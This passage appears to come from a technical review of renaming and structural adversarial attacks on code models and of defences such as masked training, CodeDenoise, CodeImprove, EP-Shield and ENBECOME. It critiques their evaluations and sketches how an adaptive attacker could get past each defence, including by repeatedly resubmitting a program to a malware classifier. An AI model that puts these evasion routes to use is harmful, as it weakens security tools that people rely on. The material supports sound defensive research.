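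Zhou and colleagues do not report values for λ or for k, the number of hidden identifiers. Both should matter. If k is small, an average method keeps most of its names, and the model learns little about doing without them. If k is large, the masked copy may contain too little information to justify the comment. Anyone using the method on another dataset has to tune both values again.

Masked training makes the altered copy of each program by hiding names, which requires no attack and no queries to the model. An adversarial example needs a name that hurts the particular model, and finding one takes queries. At 17 queries per program, running ACCENT once over the Java training set would take about 1.2 million queries, and the examples would go out of date as the weights changed. Masked training does compute a second loss for every program, so each step should take roughly twice as long.

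However, masking can make the target comment impossible to infer from the code. If every name in the `avg_velocity` function is hidden, the code divides one unknown number by another. The result could be a speed, a density or a price per kilogram, but the target comment still contains the word "velocity". The model can lower the loss only by learning which comments are common for such code, or by memorising the program. Zhou and colleagues limited ACCENT to names with related meanings because of the same problem, but masked training has no such limit.

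### How much it recovered

Zhou and colleagues compared masked training with data augmentation, in which they added ACCENT's adversarial examples to the training set. For the Transformer on Java, the attack had lowered BLEU by 31.35 points. Masked training recovered about 86% of that loss. Augmentation recovered about 16%, which raised BLEU to only 18.10.

Results were weaker for models other than the Transformer. Masked training recovered only about 14% of the loss for the GNN on Java, or roughly three points, possibly because its graph encoder depends on something that hiding names doesn't change. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. For CSCG on Python, augmentation did better than masking. The benefit of masked training therefore depends heavily on the model.

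The 16% figure may also understate the benefit of augmentation. All four researchers behind the earlier augmentation study also worked on ACCENT. In that study, they ran MHM on 9,957 of the 69,708 Java training programs, added the altered copies to the training data and trained the same two basic models from scratch. The test replaced three identifiers per program.

| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Attacked, ordinary training | Clean, augmented | Attacked, augmented |
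|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.58 | 14.97 | 45.41 | 26.77 |
| LSTM | 35.47 | 19.65 | 39.07 | 25.40 |

Augmentation recovered about 40% of the Transformer's loss here and 36% of the LSTM's, and clean scores rose. The attack was different, so the 40% and the 16% can't be compared exactly, but masking's advantage over augmentation is probably smaller than the ACCENT experiment suggests. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the amount of altered training data, since masked training alters every program, while the earlier study added an altered copy of only one in seven.

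An example from the augmentation study shows how hard such recoveries are to interpret. The method `isPackageAccess` checks `(modifiers & ACCESS_TEST) == _NUM`. When MHM renames it `statistic`, the ordinary Transformer writes a garbled comment about returning true or false. The retrained model writes "learn whether a given set of modifiers implies package access", which is almost the reference comment, even though the word "package" no longer appears in the altered code. The model may have learned what this kind of bit test means in Java, or it may have seen a very similar method in training, which would not help much with unfamiliar code.

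BLEU adds another uncertainty because it rewards matching words rather than matching meaning. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) shows that reference comments in a standard dataset often repeat words from the function's name, and that scores rise with the overlap between code and comment. After a renaming, a model might write a correct comment in different words and still lose most of its score. The attack may therefore harm readers less than the fall from 44.58 to 13.23 suggests. Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend adding human evaluation for this reason. They also point out that different implementations of BLEU give different results, so a score of 40 in one study can't be compared with a score of 20 in another.

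### Whether the attack was run again

Zhou and colleagues never state that they ran ACCENT again on the retrained models. They may have reused the old adversarial examples, since in their worked examples the original and retrained models receive the same altered program. One of their results also suggests this, because after augmentation Rencos scored higher on attacked Python programs than on clean ones. A new attack should rarely raise the score, since ACCENT keeps the replacement that lowers BLEU most. It could occasionally do so because ACCENT tests replacements one at a time and never checks the combination, but a higher average over 13,000 programs would be odd.

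If so, the 86% applies only to old examples. *XOXO* repeated an attack on retrained defect detectors and found that two of the three were no harder to fool than before retraining, so an adaptive attack could give a very different result.

Repeating ACCENT would have been easy, taking about 150,000 queries for the whole Java test set, and masked training might not have failed badly. With five candidates for each of three names, ACCENT can choose among only 216 versions of a method, including those that keep some of the old names, and all the candidates are close in meaning to the originals. An attack like RNNS, which searches a large collection of real variable names, would have many more versions to choose from.

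WIR-Random, an attack in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023), also uses masking. It replaces each identifier with "UNK", measures how much the model's probabilities change, and then renames the most influential identifiers first. Masked training teaches a model to tolerate this replacement, so the ranking would probably be less useful to the attacker. An attacker could get around this by substituting real names instead of "UNK" when ranking identifiers, as ACCENT does.

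### A missing name and a wrong name

Masked training prepares a model for missing names, which it sees as an unknown-word symbol that carries no information, but an attacker supplies names like `statistic` that give the model false information. Nothing in the training data teaches the model to rely less on names that look normal. Because the loss also includes the original programs, training even rewards the model for relying on such names.

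Haldar and Hockenmaier provide some evidence that wrong names are harder to deal with. They changed only the function names in a set of Python functions. In one version, they hid each name by shifting every letter one place along the alphabet, so `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`. In another, they gave each function a different function's name, such as `train`. They tested CodeT5 after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the same kind of altered code.

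| Function names | BLEU, ordinary fine-tuning | BLEU, fine-tuned on the same change | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.66 | – | – |
| Hidden | 11.59 | 14.80 | 53% |
| Misleading | 11.34 | 13.12 | 28% |

Hidden and misleading names did about the same damage at first, but retraining repaired much less of the damage from misleading names, which still misled a model trained on them. Haldar and Hockenmaier did not test whether training on hidden names helps with misleading ones, which masked training relies on. Their result gives no reason to expect training on hidden names to work better than training directly on misleading ones.

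CodeT5 relies heavily on function names. It scored higher when given only the first line of each function, which contains the name and parameters (13.94), than when given the whole function body with the name hidden (11.59). Llama 2, a larger language model that the researchers prompted with ten examples instead of fine-tuning, showed the opposite pattern. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 18.16 on the first line alone and 21.25 on the full function with the name hidden. Masked training was meant to reduce this reliance on names, which is weaker in larger models but still present.

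### Later uses of hidden names

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the exact experiment on pretrained models such as CodeBERT. These models learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, but renaming attacks still fool them. Pretraining may not be a substitute for masked training, because it teaches a model to guess a missing name from its surroundings, while masked training trains it to write the comment without the name.

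The closest later test is RoFTCodeSum, which Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026) present in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*. They fine-tuned two small code language models, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), to write comments for Python functions. They used three versions of the training data: the original code, a copy with function names replaced by symbols like `func_1`, and a copy with local identifiers also replaced by symbols like `var_1`. Both copies kept the names of external libraries and API calls.

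Simply training on all three versions together is close to masked training. RoFTCodeSum adds a technique called meta-learning, which adjusts a model so that it adapts quickly to new data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Update the weights on original code in the ordinary way: θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ).
2. Make a temporary copy θ′ of the weights for each of the two altered versions, and split that version's batch into two halves.
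3. Adjust the copy on the first half: θ′ ← θ′ − β · ∇L(θ′).
4. Measure the adjusted copy's loss on the second half, add up these losses for the two versions, and use the gradient of the sum to update the real weights θ.

The model therefore learns from how well it does after a short practice run on altered code, as well as from its immediate mistakes. The table gives BLEU scores. "Staged training" means the model sees the three versions in order from easiest to hardest.

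| Training | DeepSeek-Coder, original | Function names hidden | Local names hidden too | Qwen2.5-Coder, original | Function names hidden | Local names hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code only | 23.87 | 20.93 | 15.78 | 22.75 | 20.45 | 17.88 |
| All three versions together | 24.39 | 22.28 | 21.22 | 23.28 | 21.38 | 20.57 |
| Staged training | 23.77 | 21.87 | 20.72 | 22.73 | 21.10 | 20.16 |
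| RoFTCodeSum | 24.94 | 23.18 | 22.39 | 23.60 | 21.98 | 21.27 |

With all names hidden, plain training on the three versions recovered 67% of the lost score for DeepSeek-Coder and 55% for Qwen2.5-Coder. RoFTCodeSum recovered 82% and 70%. Scores on the original code rose slightly under both methods, which supports the idea that a model can learn to work without names and still use them when they are present.

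These figures come from an easier test than ACCENT. The test programs contain the same kind of neutral symbols as the training programs, and nobody searched for names that would mislead the models. The results are encouraging for commenting decompiled or badly written code, where names are missing or useless, but much less reassuring about attacks.

Large general-purpose models without special training still have the weakness of relying on names. Zeng and colleagues replaced the names in 2,000 Python functions and measured how close the models' comments were in meaning to the reference comments. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.06 to 52.09, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 64.24 to 55.20. *When Names Disappear* (2025), which included newer models, reports average declines of about 9 to 12 points for comments on single methods. For whole classes, the comments often described the control flow line by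 line instead of stating the code's purpose. Programs from coding competitions were hardly affected, which the paper connects with their less informative variable names. This fits the reasoning behind masked training, that a model can't rely on clues its data rarely contain.

*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) instead presents CGBridge, which gives a language model a graph of the program's structure along with the text. Replacing function and variable names with random ones lowered the score of an ordinary fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters by 15.2%, but lowered the score of the version with graphs by only 0.3%. Another language model graded the comments, because word-overlap measures make little sense once the names have changed. Like the other tests in this group, this one used random names rather than names chosen to mislead.

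Another approach is to replace identifiers with other names instead of masking them. *VulnScout-C* (2026) trains a small detector for vulnerabilities in C code by randomly renaming identifiers with a probability of 0.2, consistently within each program. It also swaps equivalent expressions, such as `i++` and `i = i + 1`. Like masking, random renaming takes little computation and needs no attack, but it trains the model on wrong names instead of missing ones. It suits vulnerability detection better than comment generation, because whether code is vulnerable doesn't depend on its names. For comment generation, Ding, Huang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack and Robustness Improvement on Code Summarization*, used adversarial training on examples from their own attack, CREATE, and report that it made the model more robust.

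### Changes to the structure of the program

ACCENT renames identifiers and masked training hides them, so the defence has been tested only on the part of the program it masks. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks that rewrite a program's structure to future work. Such attacks are common. In the review by Asgari and colleagues, about 64% of the studies insert dead code and 58% change the control flow.

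Zeng and colleagues trained separate sets of models on dead code and on code with hidden names, and tested each set only on the kind of change it was trained on. In their test, inserting ten lines of dead code lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score by only 0.79 points after ordinary fine-tuning, while hiding the names lowered it by about eight. But their inserted code was generic, whereas attacks such as GraphCodeAttack select dead code for its effect on the model.

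Like MARVEL and training without names, masked training may make a model more dependent on structure, and so more vulnerable to structural edits. The size of this effect may depend on the model. When Haldar and Hockenmaier removed all keywords, operators and punctuation, the score of PaLM 2, another large language model, fell from 19.23 to 11.92, but hiding function names lowered it by only half a point. Removing operators breaks a program, so this is not an attack, but the result suggests that large models depend more on structure than on function names. For these models, a defence that covers only names would not address the larger dependence.

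## Repairing inputs after deployment: CodeDenoise and CodeImprove

CodeDenoise and CodeImprove are passive defences that developers can add to a model already in service. Both rewrite a program when the model's answer to it looks unreliable. The filter for code2vec could only hide a suspicious name, while CodeDenoise replaces the name with a better one and CodeImprove can also restructure the code. Both are meant to fix a model's ordinary mistakes, so there is little evidence on how well they work against deliberate attacks.

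### How CodeDenoise picks out suspect answers

*On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) presents CodeDenoise, a module that runs after a deployed classifier. The correct answer for a new program is unknown, so CodeDenoise first has to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. It uses an idea from randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers.

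The first version of randomised smoothing with a proof was PixelDP, which *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a tighter proof. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = argmax over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

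Here ε is random noise added to the image x, and σ sets its strength. The defender makes many noisy copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. If f answers "cat" for 900 of 1,000 copies, g answers "cat". The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer cannot change within a certain distance of x.

CodeDenoise renames identifiers because source code cannot be blurred like an image. For a program with n identifiers, it makes n copies. In each copy, it replaces one randomly chosen identifier with a random name from the model's vocabulary that the program does not already use. If the model's most common answer for the copies differs from its answer for the original program, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as suspect and starts a repair. Otherwise, it returns the original answer.

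CodeDenoise uses the vote only to flag likely mistakes. When Tian and colleagues used the majority answer as the final prediction on defect prediction, they corrected only 1.47% of the model's mistakes, compared with 20.92% for the full method.

This alarm is better at catching answers that are unstable in general than answers that depend on one bad name. If one name out of six causes the mistake, only one of the six copies replaces it on average. The model may well repeat the mistake on the other five, which still contain the name.

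### Replacing the misleading name

CodeDenoise then ranks the identifiers in the suspect program by attention, the weight that each layer of a Transformer gives to each part of the input. It averages the weights of token i over all n layers:

Wᵢ = (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₙ) / n

An identifier's score is the highest W among its tokens. Starting with the highest-ranked identifier, CodeDenoise works as follows:

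1. Hide the identifier and let a second model predict a name for the gap.
2. If the program already contains that name, move on to the next identifier.
3. Otherwise, put the new name in every place where the old one occurred and run the classifier. If the answer changes, return the new answer and stop.
4. If the answer stays the same but the classifier's confidence in it falls, keep the new name. If not, restore the old one. Then move on to the next identifier.
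5. If the list runs out, return the original answer.

The second model is CodeBERT fine-tuned to fill in hidden identifiers. Tian and colleagues train it only on programs that the classifier classifies correctly, because a model trained on all the data might suggest names that are natural but misleading.

In their example, a CodeBERT classifier mislabels a Python bubble sort as a selection sort. Of the program's six identifiers, `a1_selection` contributes most to this answer. Renaming it to `count`, the second model's prediction, corrects the answer to "bubble sort". Replacing any of the other five identifiers did not help, nor did replacing `a1_selection` with any of 20 random names from the dataset, so the repair needs both the right identifier and a suitable new name.

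The procedure accepts the first answer that differs from the original. If the original answer was wrong, the new one must be right in a yes-or-no task, but it may also be wrong in a task with many possible answers.

### How many mistakes CodeDenoise corrects

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on six datasets, producing 18 models. The tasks were authorship attribution, defect prediction on CodeChef, and sorting programs by the problem they solve, with 104 to 1,000 possible problems. On the full test sets, CodeDenoise corrected 21.91% of the wrong answers and made 0.09% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.04% on average. The share of mistakes corrected ranged from 5.12% to 40.91%, but the highest figure comes from correcting just nine of 22 misattributed files.

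Tian and colleagues also compared CodeDenoise with ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on half of its test set and tested both methods on the other half. CodeDenoise corrected 22.39% of the models' mistakes and fine-tuning corrected 9.55%. Average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.0% with CodeDenoise and to 91.4% with fine-tuning. The small gain from fine-tuning is not surprising, because the extra data was only about an eighth to a sixth the size of the original training data. The extra data also consisted of ordinary programs, not adversarial examples, so the comparison does not show whether CodeDenoise is better than adversarial training.

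CodeDenoise took 0.48 seconds per input. This appears to be an average over all programs, including those it left unchanged, since the test took 35.98 hours for about 270,000 programs. Fine-tuning took 133.22 hours but adds no time per query. At these rates, CodeDenoise would have taken more total time than fine-tuning after about 55,000 queries per model.

Tian and colleagues also replaced one part of CodeDenoise at a time. The table gives averages over the 18 models.

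| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Identifiers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm based on the classifier's own uncertainty | 16.91% | 0.52% | 2.25 |
| Identifiers picked at random | 14.65% | 0.41% | 3.79 |
| New names picked at random | 10.84% | 0.52% | 3.27 |
| Names from CodeBERT without the extra training | 15.50% | 0.34% | 2.27 |
| Full CodeDenoise | 21.91% | 0.09% | 1.58 |

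The alarm is the most important part of CodeDenoise. When Tian and colleagues removed it and repaired every program in the defect-prediction task, the share of correct predictions that became wrong rose from 0.28% to 13.32%. The models are right about 84% of the time on this task, so this would lower accuracy by about 11 points. In another test, Tian and colleagues repaired only the programs that the models had misclassified, which corrected 40.67% of those predictions. Corrections at that rate would add only about 6.5 points, so CodeDenoise without its alarm would probably make the models less accurate.

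The second test also shows that the repair step would leave about 59% of the mistakes uncorrected even with a perfect alarm.

CodeDenoise can correct some more mistakes if the defender uses more computation. Making five times as many copies raised the share of mistakes corrected to 25.99% and turned slightly fewer right answers wrong, but took 1.63 seconds per input. Renaming up to five identifiers in each copy gave a similar increase in corrections but turned about three times as many right answers wrong. CodeDenoise also needs the model's attention weights and probabilities, so a company that rents a model through an API may not be able to use it.

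### CodeImprove: more kinds of edit and a slower search

Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang (2025), in *CodeImprove*, also start by looking for unreliable answers. They first tested ten existing measures of model uncertainty on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa, a model trained on ordinary text. They scored each measure by AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher reliability score than a wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and none of the ten scored above 0.624.

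CodeImprove instead checks whether the model's earlier layers already support its final answer. Its developers take the first k layers of the model, freeze them and train a small classifier on top. Repeating this at different depths gives a set of sub-models, each of which scores the full model's answer y:

- If the sub-model also ranks y first, its score is p(y) + [p(y) − p(second choice)].
- If it prefers another answer, its score is p(y) − [p(first choice) − p(y)].

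If the full model classifies a function as vulnerable, a sub-model that gives this answer a probability of 0.8 scores it 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while one that gives it 0.4 scores it 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. CodeImprove takes a weighted average of the scores and treats the answer as suspect if the average is below 0.3 for vulnerability detection or 0.2 for defect prediction. The printed formula depends on whether the answer is correct, which is unknown in deployment, so "correct" presumably means that the sub-model agrees with the full model.

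This check reached AUCs between 0.781 and 0.924. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, it flagged 70.4% of the wrong answers and 13.7% of the right ones.

For a suspect program, CodeImprove searches for a version that its sub-models agree on. It uses 15 kinds of edit, including renaming, converting loops, rewriting `a < b` as `b > a`, splitting declarations, reordering independent statements and inserting code that never runs. A genetic algorithm applies each edit to the program, keeps the better-scoring half of the results, combines and mutates them, and repeats this up to three times. The model then takes the best version as input if it passes the threshold, and the original program otherwise.

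In one CodeChef example, CodeBERT finds no defect in a program that prints wrong output, and its answer scores only 0.0221. After CodeImprove splits and reorders some statements and rewrites a comparison and an increment, the score rises to 0.7377 and the model gives the right answer.

At least one of the 15 edits is not clearly safe. It deletes comments and statements that print debugging hints, with `printf()` as the example. On CodeChef the correct label depends on what the program prints, so deleting the wrong print statement could change that label.

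The table gives the main results in per cent. The column for all mistakes corrected is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mistakes flagged | Flagged mistakes corrected | All mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 62.74 | 71.52 | 70.4 | 39.9 | 28.1 | 2.6 |
| Vulnerabilities, RoBERTa | 61.56 | 68.81 | 60.4 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
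| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 62.40 | 65.26 | 47.2 | 23.1 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| Defects, CodeBERT | 81.98 | 84.53 | 57.9 | 32.8 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Defects, RoBERTa | 80.02 | 82.91 | 58.1 | 32.2 | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 81.91 | 83.45 | 56.1 | 27.2 | 15.3 | 1.4 |

Rathnasuriya and colleagues report that CodeImprove beats CodeDenoise on defect prediction with CodeBERT, correcting 32.8% of mistakes against 20.45%. However, CodeImprove's figure is a share of the mistakes it flagged, while CodeDenoise's is a share of all the model's mistakes. As a share of all mistakes, CodeImprove corrects about 19%, which is consistent with the accuracy figures in the table. The two tools are therefore about equally good on this task, although they ran on different training splits and CodeImprove turned more correct predictions into wrong ones.

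CodeImprove is much slower, taking between 49.92 and 59.4 seconds to adapt one program. It adapts only flagged programs, which are about a third of those in vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, so the average in that setting is closer to 20 seconds per query. This might be acceptable for an overnight scan of a codebase, but not for a tool that a programmer is waiting for.

### Shifting the embedding, or repairing the output

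Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, propose a faster method that shifts the program's embedding in a direction that raises the reliability score, instead of rewriting the program. SPACE uses similar shifts during training but looks for the most harmful ones. On vulnerability detection, the shifts raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.36% to 76.75% and GraphCodeBERT's from 62.99% to 68.32%, and took two to three seconds per input. The paper's accuracy figures for rewritten programs are identical to CodeImprove's, so they add no new evidence.

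Rathnasuriya and Yang report that both methods preserved program behaviour, which they confirmed by comparing outputs. It is unclear how this check applies to a shifted embedding, which may not correspond to any program that can be run. They also plan to extend the approach to models that write code. The usual uncertainty measures were again close to guessing there, with AUCs between 0.466 and 0.666 for two 7-billion-parameter code language models.

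CodEn, a system from June 2026, repairs the output instead of the input. Editing names until the answer improves is less practical for a generation model than for a classifier, because a small change to the input can alter the whole output. CodEn combines several measures of output quality to identify poor results, then uses a large language model to write alternatives and choose the best. It improved exact matches in bug fixing by 17.51% to 30.64% on one dataset and BLEU scores for comments by 5.72% to 11.79%. These gains are on ordinary inputs. If an attacker renames the variables, the language model doing the repair also receives the misleading names.

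### Tests on deliberate attacks

Tian and colleagues ran one small test of CodeDenoise against an attack, using ALERT to make adversarial examples for the three defect-prediction models. CodeDenoise flagged 90.59% of the examples and repaired 56.17%. Tian and colleagues do not state whether the second figure is a share of all the examples or only of those flagged. The overall repair rate is therefore either 56% or about 51%, and close to half of the examples still caused wrong predictions.

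The high detection rate may partly reflect how ALERT works. An attack that stops as soon as the model's answer changes leaves a program that the model only just gets wrong. Many random renamings will change the answer again, and CodeDenoise's alarm is good at catching such programs.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues did not test CodeImprove against any attack. Its edits include loop conversions and renaming, which might undo some adversarial changes by accident, but none of its edits removes dead code.

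Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest test of input repair against deliberate renaming in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. They noticed that most adversarial names look odd to a reader. GPT-4 scored the great majority of examples from four renaming attacks one or two out of five for naturalness. They then built a tool, EP-Shield, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on GPT-4's scores and corrections. EP-Shield scores the names in a program, then replaces the unnatural ones.

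The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each defence handled successfully. CodeGPT and PLBART are pretrained code models. The first three rows average results over the four attacks used to build EP-Shield. The last row shows results for RNNS, an attack that EP-Shield's training data did not include.

| Task | CodeBERT, adversarial fine-tuning | CodeBERT, EP-Shield | CodeGPT, adversarial fine-tuning | CodeGPT, EP-Shield | PLBART, adversarial fine-tuning | PLBART, EP-Shield |
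|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.32 | 98.81 | 20.82 | 98.22 | 89.77 | 98.64 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22 | 95.93 | 88.45 | 93.39 | 87.51 | 87.24 |
| Comment generation | 74.74 | 91.08 | 65.86 | 89.00 | 80.22 | 89.70 |
| Vulnerability detection, RNNS | 73.02 | 99.50 | 66.00 | 97.34 | 82.35 | 87.32 |

EP-Shield also did better than adversarial fine-tuning on authorship attribution, a task that was not in its training data, but it repaired only 69% to 77% of the examples. Misleading names may be harder to repair when the task depends on personal naming habits, because a more conventional name may not be the one the author would choose.

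These success rates are probably too high. Before splitting the data into training and test halves, Mu and colleagues removed every example that GPT-4 had failed to repair. The test therefore contains only examples that GPT-4 could repair, which favours EP-Shield over adversarial fine-tuning. Their printed training formula also gives the repair model the original program, which a defender would not have, alongside the altered one. If the tests did the same, the repair model could have copied the old names.

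The rates also cover only the repair step. EP-Shield would first have to recognise that a program has been altered. At the threshold Mu and colleagues recommend, it wrongly flags between 3.91% and 9.47% of clean programs, depending on the task. Judging by GPT-4's scores, it would also miss about 43% of the examples that one of the attacks, Beam-Attack, made for CodeBERT's comment generator. Repairing every program would avoid these misses, but Mu and colleagues do not report how this would affect accuracy on clean code.

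*CodePurify* (2024) applies a similar kind of repair to backdoors, where the aim is to remove a trigger that an attacker planted during training.

### An attacker who knows about the repair

The tests of CodeDenoise and EP-Shield appear to use adversarial examples computed against the undefended model, so they are not adaptive. An attacker could run ALERT unchanged against the whole system if the system returns its confidence along with its answer.

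Such an attacker could target CodeDenoise's alarm, because the repair never starts if the vote agrees with the wrong answer. By default, CodeDenoise changes only one name in each copy of the program, so if an attacker renames several variables to push the model towards the same wrong label, the model could still misclassify most of the copies. MHM already renames almost every variable in some programs. The vote is also random, so an attacker who needs to get past a malware classifier only once could submit the same program several times.

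An attacker could exploit CodeDenoise's repair step by finding a program that the classifier gets right but CodeDenoise flags, so that the repair changes the correct answer to a wrong one. Even with no attacker involved, the repair step overturned 13.32% of correct answers when Tian and colleagues applied it to every program.

An attacker could also use EP-Shield's naturalness score. Mu and colleagues themselves suggest using it to constrain renaming attacks, so that an attack keeps only names that score well. The resulting adversarial examples would be less likely to trigger the detector and would give the repair model fewer odd names to replace. The constraint would also leave the attacker fewer names to choose from, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

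Results on images suggest that these weaknesses matter. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways to clean up images of web-shop pages before a model reads them. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the clean-up to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are large. *Keep It Real* (2025), another study of image clean-up, warns that researchers often overstate the robustness of defences they have not tested against tailored attacks. The image attacks used gradients through the clean-up step. A program rewriter does not readily provide such gradients, but black-box attacks on code do not need them.

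An attacker can also leave names unchanged and edit only a program's structure. Against an attack like Strike, from Duan and colleagues, CodeDenoise would leave all the structural edits in place. Its alarm might still detect that the model's answer is unstable, but it could only rename variables that were not the cause. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot handle structural noise and leave this to future work.

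## Random renaming and majority voting: ENBECOME

ENBECOME, which Han and colleagues introduced in March 2026, runs a classifier on renamed copies of a program and returns the majority answer. CodeDenoise also classifies renamed copies, but only to decide whether to start a repair. ENBECOME is a passive defence that needs no training and no access to the model's weights. In tests on defect detection, it cut the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%. Han and colleagues also derive a certified radius, the number of identifiers an attacker may change without being able to alter the defended answer. However, the proof has gaps, and the success rates were probably measured on old adversarial examples.

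### How the vote works

ENBECOME handles each incoming program in four steps:

1. Pick about 90% of the identifiers at random and make random edits to their characters, so that the names change but the program still does the same thing.
2. Repeat this with new random choices until there are 100 copies.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Return the most common answer.

This is randomised smoothing, with edits to names in place of the noise that Cohen and colleagues add to images.

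Suppose a program has seven identifiers, two of which are misleading names planted by an attacker, and each copy keeps one identifier, chosen at random, intact. About 2/7 of the copies, or 29 of the 100, will keep a planted name. Even if all 29 give the wrong answer, the other 71 can outvote them. This assumes that a planted name no longer misleads the model once a few of its characters have changed.

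Editing nine names out of ten did not reduce CodeBERT's clean accuracy on defect detection, which was 61.86% without the defence and 62.15% with it, because whether a function is vulnerable depends on what the code does. Han and colleagues describe the 0.29-point difference as a drop in their summary, but their results show a rise. Other tasks would suffer more. Hiding every variable name lowered code2vec's F1 score in method naming by about 20 points. Han and colleagues tested ENBECOME only on classification. A comment generator would also need a different way to combine its answers, because 100 generated sentences rarely match word for word.

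### Comparison with SPACE and RoPGen

Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with two active defences on CodeBERT: SPACE, which trains on small shifts in identifier embeddings, and RoPGen, which trains on code rewritten in other styles. The attacks were MHM and ALERT, which rename identifiers, and CODA, which also restructures the program. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with clean accuracy in the last row for each task.

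| Task | Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME, 100 copies | ENBECOME, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 | 8.38 |
| Defects | ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 | 8.62 |
| Defects | CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 | 13.32 |
| Defects | Average | 42.43 | 21.77 | 27.29 | 9.74 | 10.10 |
| Defects | Clean accuracy | 61.86 | 63.40 | 64.23 | 62.15 | 62.18 |
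| Clones | MHM | 8.71 | 2.19 | 5.76 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Clones | ALERT | 17.73 | 3.92 | 10.64 | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Clones | CODA | 38.10 | 10.51 | 21.03 | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Clones | Average | 21.51 | 5.54 | 12.47 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Clones | Clean accuracy | 96.72 | 97.30 | 97.05 | 96.72 | 96.62 |

Han and colleagues report RoPGen's average on clone detection as 3.52, but its three rows average 5.54, which the table uses. The correction widens ENBECOME's lead. SPACE and RoPGen have higher clean accuracy by at most two points, a small advantage for defences that require retraining.

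These scores probably come from existing adversarial examples rather than new attacks on each defended model. Han and colleagues define the attack success rate over a set of adversarial examples derived from the test data and evaluate every defence on the same datasets. They do not report running MHM, ALERT or CODA against the voting system or the retrained models. The figures for SPACE also suggest that the examples were reused. When Wang and colleagues ran the three attacks on a CodeBERT model trained with SPACE for the same task, the attacks succeeded 62% to 97% of the time, compared with 23% to 30% in Han and colleagues' test.

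The attacks were also weaker before any defence was applied. CODA fooled the undefended CodeBERT on 44.39% of programs here, compared with 97.78% in Wang and colleagues' test. The ranking of the defences may still hold, but the success rates don't measure what a new search would achieve.

CODA's results give slight evidence of how voting handles structural changes. On defect detection, CODA did slightly better than MHM and ALERT against ENBECOME, and it was the only attack on that task that did better when the number of copies rose to 1,000. This is expected, since every copy keeps the attacker's rewritten loops. But most of CODA's success comes from renaming, so a purely structural attack such as GraphCodeAttack would be a better test, and Han and colleagues did not run one.

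### Larger models and other tasks

The next table covers five models on defect detection, with ALERT as the attack. StarCoder and CodeLlama are language models trained on code and are much larger than the other three. The radius is the average number of identifiers that the certificate covers.

| Model | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ENBECOME | ALERT, no defence | ALERT, ENBECOME | Radius | Share of identifiers |
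|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 | 63.10 | 79.11 | 25.46 | 1.43 | 17% |
| CodeBERT | 61.86 | 62.15 | 46.80 | 8.74 | 1.85 | 22% |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 | 63.61 | 77.88 | 13.32 | 1.61 | 22% |
| StarCoder | 50.14 | 49.01 | 86.54 | 30.04 | 1.74 | 24% |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 | 45.75 | 68.74 | 28.65 | 1.02 | 13% |

The success rate fell by at least 40 points for all four models other than CodeBERT. The results for StarCoder and CodeLlama mean little, however, because neither model is good at the task. If the test functions are the usual ones from Devign, always answering "not vulnerable" would be right about 54% of the time, and both models score below that even without any attack. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well voting would work for a large model that can find vulnerabilities.

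Neither the attack success rate nor the radius means much without clean accuracy. A classifier that always outputs "not vulnerable" has an attack success rate of zero, and all its copies agree on every program, so it gets the largest radius that the formula allows. A defence that pushed a model towards its most common output would look robust by both measures.

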